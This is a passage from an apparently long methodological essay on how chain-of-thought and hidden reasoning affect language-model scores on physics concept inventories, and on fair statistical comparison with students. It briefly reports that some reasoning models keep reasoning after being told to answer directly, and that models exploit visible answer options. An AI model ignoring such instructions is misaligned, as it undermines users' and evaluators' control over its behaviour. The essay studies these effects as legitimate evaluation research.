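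MMLU, which resembles a collection of student exams, is more informative. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 83.4% to 87.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 81.1% to 81.3%. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and found that questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. This division is crude, since the sign can come from the response, but it separates calculation questions from the rest reasonably well.

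Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution, such as writing a set of equations, from carrying it out. On mathematics and logic problems, most of the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting came from working through the steps in writing, and little came from making a plan and then answering immediately. A concept inventory item usually requires the test-taker to pick the right principle and then carry out only a few steps. These results suggest that asking a model for step-by-step reasoning should raise its score little on a test like the FCI.

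GPT-5.2's gain of 12 points on a conceptual test doesn't contradict this, because it came from hidden reasoning rather than a prompt that asks for steps. Hidden reasoning corrected physics that the model had misapplied in its visible derivations on Q17 and Q21. Developers train models to use hidden reasoning to find and revise such mistakes. The models in the 2024 study had no comparable reasoning mode, and prompting them for steps doesn't supply one.

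### When reasoning lowers the score

Psychologists know several tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, turned six of them into tests for language models. On three, chain of thought did clear damage:

- The models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, and most of the other models dropped by between 2 and 9 points.
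- The models had to pick out a face they had just seen from five that fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse, and GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.
- The models learned to sort vehicles by a rule that had exceptions. GPT-4o needed about three rounds of feedback when it answered directly and more than twelve with chain of thought, because it kept returning to the rule and missing the exceptions.

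The face task is the one most relevant to questions with diagrams. Small differences between similar faces are hard to put into words, and so are the exact angles and positions in a physics drawing. A prompt that requires the model to describe the picture could therefore lower its accuracy on visual items.

Liu and colleagues also included a task that looks much like a concept inventory item. A drawing shows two cups of different shapes, and the model chooses which of four marked water levels would make both spill at the same angle. Chain of thought made no significant difference to any of the five models, which all scored between 31% and 42% with either prompt. But with only 100 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a change of several points.

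On the remaining two tasks, the effect depended on the model. In judging whether two statements contradicted each other, GPT-4o rose from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68%. In choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version. Llama's drop was mostly because it often gave no answer after its reasoning, which an average score doesn't distinguish from bad judgement.

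More recent work finds similar patterns in models trained to reason. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, reports that extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker intends but hurt on others, including the category "naive physics error". It suggests that the model's first answer was sometimes right, and that longer deliberation gave the model more opportunities to abandon it. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The scores on Q20 are consistent with that pattern, but 30 runs are too few to establish it for that question.

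*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions about what other people believe, reasoning models often started from the options and looked for a justification for one of them, instead of working out the answer. They resisted distractors better when they had to reach a conclusion first and then match it to the options. The distractors on a concept inventory are all answers that students have found a justification for, so this habit could lower models' scores there too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

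### Asking for reasoning and switching it on

Many of the disagreements between these studies come from differences in what each one changed. Sprague and colleagues changed an instruction and made sure the models obeyed it. Hebenstreit and colleagues also changed an instruction, but compared it with a prompt that left the model free to reason. Tufino and colleagues kept the instruction the same and switched on a trained ability.

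Adding "think step by step" to a prompt helps most when a model can reason in writing but wouldn't otherwise do so. The gain from the instruction has shrunk as models have come to reason by default. Mathstral, for example, gained 2 points from it, while Llama 3.1 gained 14. When a model already reasons by default, a small gain shows only that the instruction is redundant, and the model might still do worse without reasoning.

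Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off the reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview, so they compared it with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly. On 440 of the letter-string problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%. Their abstract highlights this difference of 36.3 points, but the comparison alone can't show how much of it is due to reasoning. GPT-4o's own score fell to 62.5% on the same problems when they asked it to reason, so reasoning probably explains most of the gap.

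A third intervention is to tell the model not to reason, which works on some models better than others. The ChatGPT models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested complied. Without written reasoning, they made more mistakes on the puzzles but still solved the great majority. According to the 2026 survey, some newer reasoning models keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, and some even solve the problem again when the prompt has given them the correct answer.

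In comparisons with students, the effect of trained reasoning usually matters more than the effect of prompting, because it is larger in current models and easier to overlook. If a paper reports that "chain of thought added only one point," the model may have already been generating pages of hidden reasoning without the added prompt. Researchers need to be able to report something more specific, for instance that GPT-5.2 gained 12.6 points from high-effort hidden reasoning when its visible response already contained a derivation.

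### Scores near 100%

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0% on the relativity inventory, 35.5 points ahead of the students, and got 17 of the 21 items right in every run. It used hidden reasoning at the default high setting, and the prompt also asked for a written derivation. There are no runs with less reasoning to compare.

A score close to 100% with written reasoning rules out a large confound only if the direct-answer score is also close to 100%, and nobody measured that score for Gemini 3 Flash. If the model would score 95% with direct answers, reasoning accounts for 2 points of its lead over these students, and it is far ahead of them in either condition. If it would score 70%, reasoning accounts for 27 points of the lead, and only 8.5 points remain.

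High scores also make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is. With hidden reasoning off, GPT-5.2 got ten items right every time, so its scores on those items could not improve. If they stayed at 100% with reasoning on, its average on the other eleven rose from 49% to 73%, a gain of 24 points, compared with 12.6 on the whole test. Counting errors instead can help. Hidden reasoning nearly halved GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers, from 26.7% to 14.1%.

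On an easy test, a model may already answer almost every question correctly. A prompt that greatly improves its reasoning can then barely raise the score, though one that harms its reasoning can still lower it. Sprague and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 98.1% on a set of simple school science questions when it answered directly and 98.9% with chain of thought. Hebenstreit and colleagues found it hard to compare prompts for the larger models because those models answered the simpler sets almost perfectly. GPT-4 averaged 98% on elementary science across all ten prompts.

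Scores on exams for adults are also nearing the maximum. In Ku's 2026 study of the law school admission test, six of the eight reasoning models scored above 90% with a single response. The remaining errors may come from very few questions. Gemini 3 Flash lost about two-thirds of its missed marks on the relativity inventory on Q16, which shows a container of water sliding down a rough slope, so any further change in its average would depend mostly on how it reads that one drawing.

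## Designing a test that isolates the effect

Each published comparison lacks a useful condition. Sprague and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought, but not on a concept inventory. Tufino and colleagues switched hidden reasoning on and off, but asked for a written derivation every time. A new study can separate the effects of written and hidden reasoning by giving one model the same items in several conditions, or arms, changing one thing at a time.

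### Five arms

Every arm uses the same model version, screenshots and opening instruction, such as "The image shows a multiple-choice question. Choose exactly one option, even if none seems to fit." Only the closing instruction and the reasoning setting change.

| Arm | Closing instruction | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | "Write one letter from A to E and nothing else." | Off |
| Letter, then explanation | "Write one letter from A to E on the first line. Then explain your reasoning step by step." | Off |
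| Reasoning, then letter | "Explain your reasoning step by step. Then write one letter from A to E on the last line." | Off |
| Letter only, with hidden reasoning | Same as "letter only" | On, at a stated effort |
| Reasoning, then letter, with hidden reasoning | Same as "reasoning, then letter" | On, at the same effort |

Different pairs of arms answer different questions.

| Question | Arms to compare |
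|---|---|
| Does it help to write the reasoning before choosing? | Reasoning, then letter − letter, then explanation |
| Does being asked for an explanation change the choice? | Letter, then explanation − letter only |
| What does hidden reasoning add to a bare letter? | Letter only with hidden reasoning − letter only |
| What does hidden reasoning add to a written derivation? | Reasoning, then letter with hidden reasoning − the same without it |
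| Does a written derivation still help once hidden reasoning is on? | The two arms with hidden reasoning |

The comparison in the first row best isolates the effect of written reasoning. Both prompts require a letter and an explanation, so the main difference is their order. Comparing "reasoning, then letter" with "letter only" also changes whether the model has to write an explanation, which could itself affect its choice. If the difference in the second row is close to zero, this is not a concern and the two baselines are interchangeable.

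Hidden and visible reasoning need separate arms because one can make the other redundant. Suppose a model scores 60% with only a letter, 75% with visible reasoning, 85% with hidden reasoning and 86% with both. Visible reasoning then adds 15 points when hidden reasoning is off but only 1 point when it is on. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. But the researchers used the medium setting for models with a reasoning setting and prompted the others for a chain of thought, so the 25 cases mix two interventions.

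Some responses will break the format. For instance, a model in the letter-only arm may write a sentence before its letter. The main analysis should count every response in the arm it came from and report the share that broke the format. A model is probably more likely to break the format on items it finds hard, so discarding those responses would leave that arm with easier items.

In the "letter, then explanation" arm, the model may answer B, then switch to D while explaining. For this comparison, researchers should score the first letter, because only that one came before the reasoning. They should also record the last letter, to see how often the model changed its answer during the explanation.

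Some models have no setting that turns off hidden reasoning. If a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can often suppress the reasoning by starting the response with an empty reasoning section. With a commercial model that always reasons, they can compare effort levels but cannot run the first three arms.

### Equal settings

The sampling settings should be the same in every arm. OpenAI's interface accepts a temperature only when reasoning is off, so the simplest option is to leave the temperature unset in all arms, although the default could still differ between arms. An extra set of letter-only runs at a chosen temperature would show how much such a difference could matter.

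Setting the temperature to zero to get steadier answers is a bad idea, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from one third to 1 across a test's questions. At a temperature of 1, it averages 67%. At zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question where that chance is above one half right and scores 75%. If only the letter-only arm ran at zero, 8 points of its score would come from the temperature.

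It also helps to alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the next. A provider can change a model or its interface during a study, and alternating spreads the change across all the arms.

### Text of equal length without content

A model that writes 300 tokens before its answer letter does far more computation than one that answers immediately. To check whether the extra computation alone explains a gain in accuracy, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, text of similar length that carries no information about the problem.

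In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced them with strings of dots up to the length of the longest one. The dots did not raise accuracy, and on two of the sets it fell slightly. Real reasoning had raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, so the content of the reasoning must have been responsible for that gain. Wei and colleagues had got the same result with dots a year earlier.

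*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models can learn to use filler tokens on certain tasks, sometimes performing as well as they do with a chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that several newer commercial models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as the numbers.

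Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Filler before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters raised scores by about 10 points less than orderly ones.

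For a concept inventory, a filler condition would use the letter-only instruction and add counting text after each question, about as long as the model's typical reasoning on that item. If real reasoning raises the score above the letter-only level but filler doesn't, length alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

A rise in score is harder to interpret because the effect depends on the filler. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, counting text lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. GPT-5.2, the model in the relativity study, went from 25% to 26% with counting text and to 33% with repetition. Subtracting one filler score from the reasoning score therefore doesn't measure what the content of the reasoning contributed. Researchers can at least try two kinds of filler and report both results. Greenblatt also notes that the gains may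 be limited to arithmetic, which concept inventories contain little of.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "...", citing evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. This removes the reasoning but doesn't match its length, so it can't control for length.

Lanham and colleagues also cut the model's real reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. On algebra problems, the full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had mostly settled on an answer before it wrote anything. This check is worth adding because many answers can change while average accuracy barely moves. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one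 point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

### Withholding the options until the reasoning is finished

A model that sees five options can work backwards from them, for example by testing each one or ruling out those that look wrong. Its reasoning may then help it choose between options without helping it solve the problem.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing the answer options before they reason, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one format, the models saw the question and its options and then reasoned. In another, they saw only the question, reasoned, and answered in their own words. All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they had the options, and the gap was larger for reasoning models.

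Lucky guesses explain only part of such a gap. If a model can solve a share *f* of the questions without options and guesses among *k* options on the rest, it should score

*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*

Raman and colleagues define exploitation as any accuracy above what a model would get by solving questions without the options and guessing on the rest. For example, a model that solves 60% of five-option questions unaided should reach 68% with guessing. If it scores 90% with the options in view, the remaining 22 points come from using them in some other way. Picking the option closest to a wrong result was not the main explanation, accounting for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options.

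They also tried a two-stage format, which a concept inventory study could use as a further arm:

1. Show the question without options and ask the model to reason and give its answer in words.
2. In the same conversation, show the options and ask for the single letter that best matches this answer.

Hidden reasoning has to be turned off in the second stage, or the model can reason again while looking at the options. Most of the reasoning models in the study didn't allow this. Raman and colleagues compared two-stage scores with ordinary scores for the Qwen3 models, which did allow it, and for the models without trained reasoning. After correcting for what each model could score from the options alone, they found that all but one still did better when they could see the options while reasoning.

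The method can't be used on many questions because they make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?" Raman and colleagues had to drop about 40% of the MMLU-Pro benchmark for this reason. The elevator item on the TUG-K could be kept, since it asks for a distance. An item that asks which of five graphs matches a motion could not, and neither could relativity items Q15 and Q16, whose options are drawings. The remaining items could therefore be a poor sample of the test.

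The second stage can also introduce errors. Qwen2.5 32B gave the right answer in words and then chose the wrong letter in 67.5% of cases, compared with 4% for DeepSeek R1 70B. To keep these errors from lowering the models' scores, Raman and colleagues counted a two-stage answer as correct if either the words or the letter was right. In a smaller study, a person can read both.

Researchers disagree about whether using the options counts as exploitation. Balepur and colleagues gave models the options without the question, and GPT-5 still got 56% of a set of school science questions right, where guessing would give about 25%. When the researchers read the reasoning of three models, they found some superficial tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question must have been, much as students with partial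 knowledge do. When the models tried to guess the question and then answered correctly, they had guessed the question correctly 83% of the time.

The main arms should show the model the answer options while it reasons, because students also see them while they think. The two-stage arm helps measure how much of the gain from reasoning depends on seeing the options. On a concept inventory, seeing them could even reduce the gain, because the distractors are plausible mistakes and might lead a model away from an answer it would have reached without them.

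### Items the model may have memorized

On a test as old as the FCI, memorized answers can raise the letter-only score and make reasoning look less useful than it is.

Suppose that on unfamiliar items a model gets 50% right when it answers with only a letter and 80% when it writes out its reasoning first, a gain of 30 points. If it has memorized 12 of the 30 items on a test and always gets those right, it scores 70% without reasoning and 88% with it. The gain shrinks to 18 points, even though reasoning helps just as much on the items it hasn't memorized.

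A high letter-only score that doesn't vary with difficulty is a warning sign. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems without reasoning and did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones. This pattern will be hard to see with only 30 items, and questions that are hard for students may not be hard for a model. Another quick check is to submit the options without the questions. A score far above chance could mean that the options reveal the answer or that the test was in the model's training data.

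The best remedy is a test that the model can't have seen, such as the relativity inventory. The paper that validated it appeared after the training cutoffs of all three models that Tufino and colleagues tested. This rules out memorized items but, as they point out, not familiarity with similar textbook problems. The researchers have since put the models' raw responses online, and these describe the drawings and work through the physics, so later models may well have trained on them. A letter-only arm on this inventory should therefore use a model whose training ended before August 2026, when the study came out.

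Rewording published items is easier. In their 2026 slides *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, Reid and Galloway asked whether ChatGPT does well on the FCI because it "knows" the test. They first repeated the work of Kortemeyer and colleagues with ten runs per item and got the same score for GPT-4o, 69%. GPT-5.2 scored 86%. They then chose five items that stand alone and need no diagram (1, 13, 25, 29 and 30) and wrote a new version of each, with the same physics in a different setting.

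Five items are too few for a conclusive result. Even if a model got all five originals right and all five new versions wrong, the exact test described below would give p = 0.06. Researchers should reword every item they can.

A reworded item has to test the same thing as the original. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) sets out criteria for this. The new item should keep the physics concept and, as far as possible, the method of solution, but change the scenario and any numbers. In a multiple-choice item, each distractor must also still correspond to the same misconception. Someone should then check that the new version is no harder, because a single word can make a large difference, as "comoving" did in the relativity item.

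Researchers can then run the letter-only and reasoning arms on both versions. If a model has memorized the original questions, its letter-only score should drop on the new versions, and it should gain more from reasoning there. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses the same logic to compare original and paraphrased benchmark questions within each model. It avoids comparing older models with newer ones, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the questions.

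Paraphrasing test questions doesn't always reveal memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that five of six models could recall benchmark questions word for word and did worse when the wording changed. DeepSeek-R1 never recalled a question exactly but could partly reconstruct many of them, and rewording hardly affected its score. A model like that has to be tested on new questions.

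### What a 30-item test can establish

Suppose a model takes a 30-item test twice, once under each condition. It gets 15 items right when the answer letter comes first and 20 when the reasoning comes first. Six items change from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of five items, or 16.7 percentage points.

The exact McNemar test asks how easily chance could produce this. The 23 items with the same result in both arms tell us nothing about which arm is better, so the test ignores them. If reasoning made no difference, each of the other seven would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as six to one, in either direction, is

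*p* = 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 16/128 = 0.125

The 1 is the number of ways all seven can go in one direction, the 7 is the number of ways exactly one can differ, and the 2 accounts for both directions. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the gain of almost 17 points is not statistically significant.

| Items in the test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain in points | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.031 |
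| 30 | 6 | 1 | 16.7 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 20.0 | 0.070 |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 23.3 | 0.039 |
| 60 | 12 | 2 | 16.7 | 0.013 |

On a short test, a single item can decide whether the result counts as significant, while the same gain on a test twice as long would be convincing. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives an example with 20 flawed questions about beams. The model Opus 5 rejected 60% of them with one instruction and 40% with another. Its behavior differed on four questions, always in the same direction, but *p* was still 0.12.

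A *p* of 0.125 doesn't show that reasoning has no effect. If we repeatedly redraw the 30 items at random, as explained below, the middle 95% of the gains runs from 0 to 33 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

Comparing the arms item by item measures the effect more precisely than comparing two totals. Treating the scores of 15 and 20 as results from separate tests gives their difference a standard error of 12.5 points. Using the paired differences reduces it to 8.4, because an item that is easy in one arm tends to be easy in the other.

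Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by luck. Researchers should name their main comparison before they collect data and correct the others for multiple comparisons. With the Holm correction, the smallest of five *p*-values must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. A statistical model of all the arms at once must include a term for each question. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a model that accounted only for each question's subject gave a standard error about 20% too large, close to that of an unpaired comparison.

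### Why more runs don't replace more items

Running each item 30 times gives a precise score for each item. It doesn't make 30 items into 900. The uncertainty in an average gain has two sources:

variance of the average gain = (variance of the true gain between items + run-to-run variance ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of items

Additional runs shrink only the second term inside the brackets. Miller gives an example for a single score that shows how soon this stops helping. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the items, the variance between items is 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. For a 30-item test, the standard errors are then:

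| Design | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 run each | 9.1 |
| 30 items, 4 runs each | 6.5 |
| 30 items, 30 runs each | 5.4 |
| 30 items, unlimited runs | 5.3 |
| 90 items, 1 run each | 5.3 |

Treating the 900 responses in the third row as independent would give a standard error of 1.7 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

In the relativity study, GPT-5.2 gained 12.6 points. With 30 runs per item, chance variation between runs gives that gain a standard error of a little over 1 point. But most of the gain came from four items. If we treat the 21 items as a sample of possible questions about relative motion, the standard error is roughly 5 points, and the gain on a similar test could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 23 points.

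The right standard error depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that only run-to-run variation matters if we care about just one specific set of questions. By that standard, GPT-5.2's gain on these 21 items is beyond reasonable doubt.

Wang also gives evidence for repeating runs. In paired comparisons on large benchmarks, results typically varied more between runs than between questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, pairing the comparisons and averaging over runs together cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging over runs helps only if the model's answers vary from run to run. Current models mostly give the same answer to a concept inventory item each time, so a handful of runs provides most of the benefit.

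To get an interval that takes the choice of items into account, resample the items and not the responses:

1. For each item, work out the share of correct runs in each arm and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw 30 items at random from the 30, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each item's difference intact.
3. Average the differences, and repeat the draw several thousand times.
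4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages.

The resampling should draw items that share a diagram or a scenario, such as FCI items 8 to 11, as a group. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. The sign-flip test can compute a *p*-value from repeated runs, which the McNemar test cannot. It reverses the sign of each item's difference at random and counts how often the average comes out as large as the real one. With one run per item, it gives the same 0.125 as above. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that includes both tests and the resampling.

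### What to report

The answer key needs checking before these scores can be relied on. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined 15 benchmarks and found that on most of them, faulty questions or keys caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. They found the faults by reading every question that at least one of several models got wrong. For a concept inventory, this takes an afternoon. Unusual keys can also cause scoring errors. Relativity item Q21 has two correct options, C and E, so a program that expected one letter would have marked many good answers wrong.

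A study with several arms should publish:

- the full prompt and settings for each arm, and the comparison that the researchers chose in advance as the main one
- the number of items, any that they dropped and why, and which items belong together
- whether the items or the key were public before the model's training ended
- the number of runs, their dates, and whether the arms alternated
- for each arm, the score, the share of non-answers, the share of responses that broke the format, the number of hidden reasoning tokens, and the error rate of the answer extraction
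- for the main comparison, how many items the model got right in both arms, in neither, and in only one or the other
- the gain with an interval from resampling items, and the run-to-run error as a separate figure
- a table of results for every item, and the raw responses

Many published studies report a single condition. A reader can still learn a good deal about the missing ones by asking:

- Where did the letter stand in the responses, and did anything come before it?
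- Was hidden reasoning on, off or at an unreported default?
- Could the model have seen the test in training?
- How many items would have to change to remove the lead over the students? On a 30-item test, a lead of 10 points is three items.
- Has anyone run the same model on similar items both with and without reasoning?
- Is the model still available? A letter-only arm with 30 items and ten runs takes 300 one-letter responses, so a reader with the test and the original prompt can often run the missing condition in an hour.

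## Setting model scores beside student scores

The gap between a model's score and a class's scores depends as much on how the students took the test as on how the model took it. Researchers usually publish the model's prompt and settings in full. They tend to report much less about how long the students had, whether they wrote anything down and how hard they tried.

### What students do during a multiple-choice test

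Students have 30 minutes for the FCI, or one minute per question, which is enough to read five options and think, but not to write much. How much students write also depends on the kind of question. In *Impact of guided reflection with peers*, Mason and Singh (2016) studied 200 students taking a final exam of 40 multiple-choice physics questions, half conceptual and half quantitative. Each student got a notebook for rough work and knew that only the chosen option would be graded. The researchers counted the questions for which each student had drawn a diagram or written anything else. The ranges in the table cover two groups of students who had been taught differently.

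| Questions per student, on average | Quantitative (of 20) | Conceptual (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| With scratch work | 15.6–16.0 | 4.0–4.2 |
| With a diagram | 4.3–5.1 | 2.7–3.5 |

The average student wrote nothing at all for at least 12 of the 20 conceptual questions, and for more than 12 if any question had both a diagram and scratch work. Concept inventories consist mainly of such questions, so students probably work out most of their answers in their heads. They may write even less on an inventory than on this exam, which counted towards their grade.

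Students who did scratch work on more questions tended to score higher on the exam. *Helping students learn effective problem solving strategies by reflecting with peers* (2016), a longer account of the study, reports this correlation as 0.39 in one group and 0.53 in the other. This doesn't show that writing raised anyone's score, because students who know more physics also have more to write down. The counts are also crude, since a single equation counts as much as a full page.

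Students also vary in effort. Waters, Amarie and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating students seriousness during selected conceptual inventory surveys*, searched completed inventories for signs that students hadn't tried, such as eight identical letters in a row, options that hardly anyone chooses, and wrong answers to all four of the easiest questions. They flagged 1.8% of about 64,000 FCI tests, and similar shares for two tests on electricity and magnetism. If the flagged students were guessing at random, leaving them out would raise the FCI average by only about half a point.

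The true share of unserious students is probably higher, because the researchers chose strict criteria to avoid flagging serious ones. Their check on easy questions caught only 41% of the simulated random guessers on the FCI. No such check can detect a student who reads every question but doesn't bother to work out the hard ones. A student average may therefore understate what the students could do. Fatigue doesn't lower a model's score in the same way if each question is asked in a fresh conversation, because question 30 is then no different from question 1.

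### Whether explaining changes people's accuracy

If writing out a solution helps a model, it might help students too. Comparing a model that writes out its solutions with students who don't would then favor the model. In psychology experiments, asking people to report their thoughts can also change how well they do, an effect psychologists call reactivity.

In their review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) cite Fox, Ericsson and Best's (2011) meta-analysis of 94 studies. It found that people who only said their thoughts aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence, but people told to explain their thinking did better.

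Double and Birney describe one exception, an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of abstract reasoning, while younger adults did not benefit. Asking people to rate their confidence after each question has also raised scores in some experiments, but not in others. Some concept inventories include such ratings, so researchers should check whether the students in a comparison had to give them.

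*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) is about short verbal puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, similar to those Hagendorff and colleagues gave to language models and people. In two studies with 201 participants, thinking aloud did not disrupt performance, and what participants said showed that most of their correct answers involved reflection. The people in Hagendorff and colleagues' comparison probably reasoned too, even though almost none of them wrote their reasoning down.

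These findings suggest that the wording of a model's prompt affects how fair the comparison is. A prompt that leaves the form of reasoning open is roughly like asking a student to think aloud. A prompt that requires the model to justify its choice with physical principles is closer to asking a student to explain, which also improves people's accuracy. The parallel is loose because models are much less able than people to reason through several steps without putting them into words.

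There is little direct evidence on physics tests. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, gave 1,131 students a 25-question test on energy and momentum after the students had covered the material. On three of the questions, the researchers removed the options and asked for a written answer with evidence and reasoning. GPT-4o judged 33%, 27% and 45% of the responses fully correct, and a person who graded a sample reached nearly the same figures. In earlier published results, 27%, 26% and 25% of students had picked the right option on these questions.

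The 20-point difference on the last question may not be a benefit of explaining, because the students who explained their answers were a different group and had practised writing such arguments all semester. They also had no distractors to mislead them and no options to guess from. To get credit, they had to give correct reasoning, which some students with a correct answer did not. One student correctly wrote that a steel block would move faster than a wooden one after a bullet hit it, but claimed that momentum is not conserved when the bullet sticks in the wood. On the original test, that student would probably have got the mark.

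A proper test would randomly assign students either to mark a letter or to explain their reasoning before marking one, and would give both groups the same items and enough time. On the relativity inventory, individual scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points out of 21, so the test would need about 230 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

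### Which condition is fair to the model

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they show on a particular occasion. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines and called for "species-fair" tests, in which neither side fails because of a constraint unrelated to the ability being tested. A student who runs out of time may be capable of more than the score suggests, and so may a model that has to begin its response with the answer. But people who accept this principle can still disagree about how to test the model.

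One approach is to let the model write out its reasoning, since students are free to think. However, prompts for written reasoning often include guidance too. The step-by-step prompt that Tufino and colleagues used, for example, contained sound advice that the students did not get. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing reasoning without guiding it, for instance with "Work on the question in any way you like, then give one letter." This is about as close as a prompt can come to providing scratch paper. How much text is fair remains an open question, since a model can write more in a minute than a student can in an hour.

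Another approach is to match the instructions and permitted aids exactly, but this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison because the same words can create different conditions. A student told to "mark one letter" can still think for a minute first. A model given the same instruction has to answer immediately if hidden reasoning is off, but may generate thousands of tokens first if it is on. There is also no way to convert a student's minutes into a model's tokens.

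Researchers can still usefully match the test conditions that have a counterpart for students, such as wording, language, pictures, options and marking rules. Tufino and colleagues name language first among the confounds in their comparison with students. Running the models on the original Italian items as well would have taken little extra work and avoided the trouble with the word "comoving". Where a condition has no counterpart, researchers can test the model with and without reasoning and report both scores.

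A researcher can also give up on matching and test the model as people use it. This is the right choice for an instructor who wants to know what a student would get by uploading a question to a chatbot. But the score then applies only to that product on the date it was tested. The company may change the model, its standing instructions or its tools without notice, and a researcher can't tell from the score which of these produced an answer.

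Some decisions, though, depend only on the answers a model gives. Tufino and colleagues conclude that a take-home version of their inventory would no longer reliably measure students' understanding, because chatbots answer most of the items almost perfectly. That conclusion doesn't depend on the student average. But the researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, with a prompt that few students would write, so their conclusion would be stronger if they had used the ordinary chat applications.

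For a comparison of physics ability, the best main condition is a prompt that invites the model to reason before answering, because a letter-only test takes away the chance to work through the problem, which every student has. The letter-only score is a useful check. If the model also outscores the students on the letter-only test with hidden reasoning off, its lead doesn't depend on written reasoning. If it leads only when it can write out its reasoning, the published claim should say so.

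### Equal averages from different answers

Even under ideal conditions, a model and a group of students can have the same average score but perform differently on individual questions. Suppose the model always gets one question right and another wrong, while half the students get each question right. Both average 50%, but their scores differ by 50 percentage points on each question.

Polverini and Gregorcic's TUG-K results from 2023 are less extreme but show the same thing. Their comparison sample was students in a remedial high-school-level physics course.

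| TUG-K | ChatGPT-4 (60 runs) | Students (471) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 41.7% | 47% |
| Median score (out of 26) | 11 | 12 |
| Middle half of the scores | 10 to 12 | 7 to 17 |
| Answer options chosen less than 5% of the time (of 130) | 61 | 19 |
| Correct on item 17 | 5% | 70% |

ChatGPT also had more items that it nearly always got right and more that it nearly always got wrong. Item 17 alone accounts for 2.5 of the 5.4 percentage points by which ChatGPT trailed the students.

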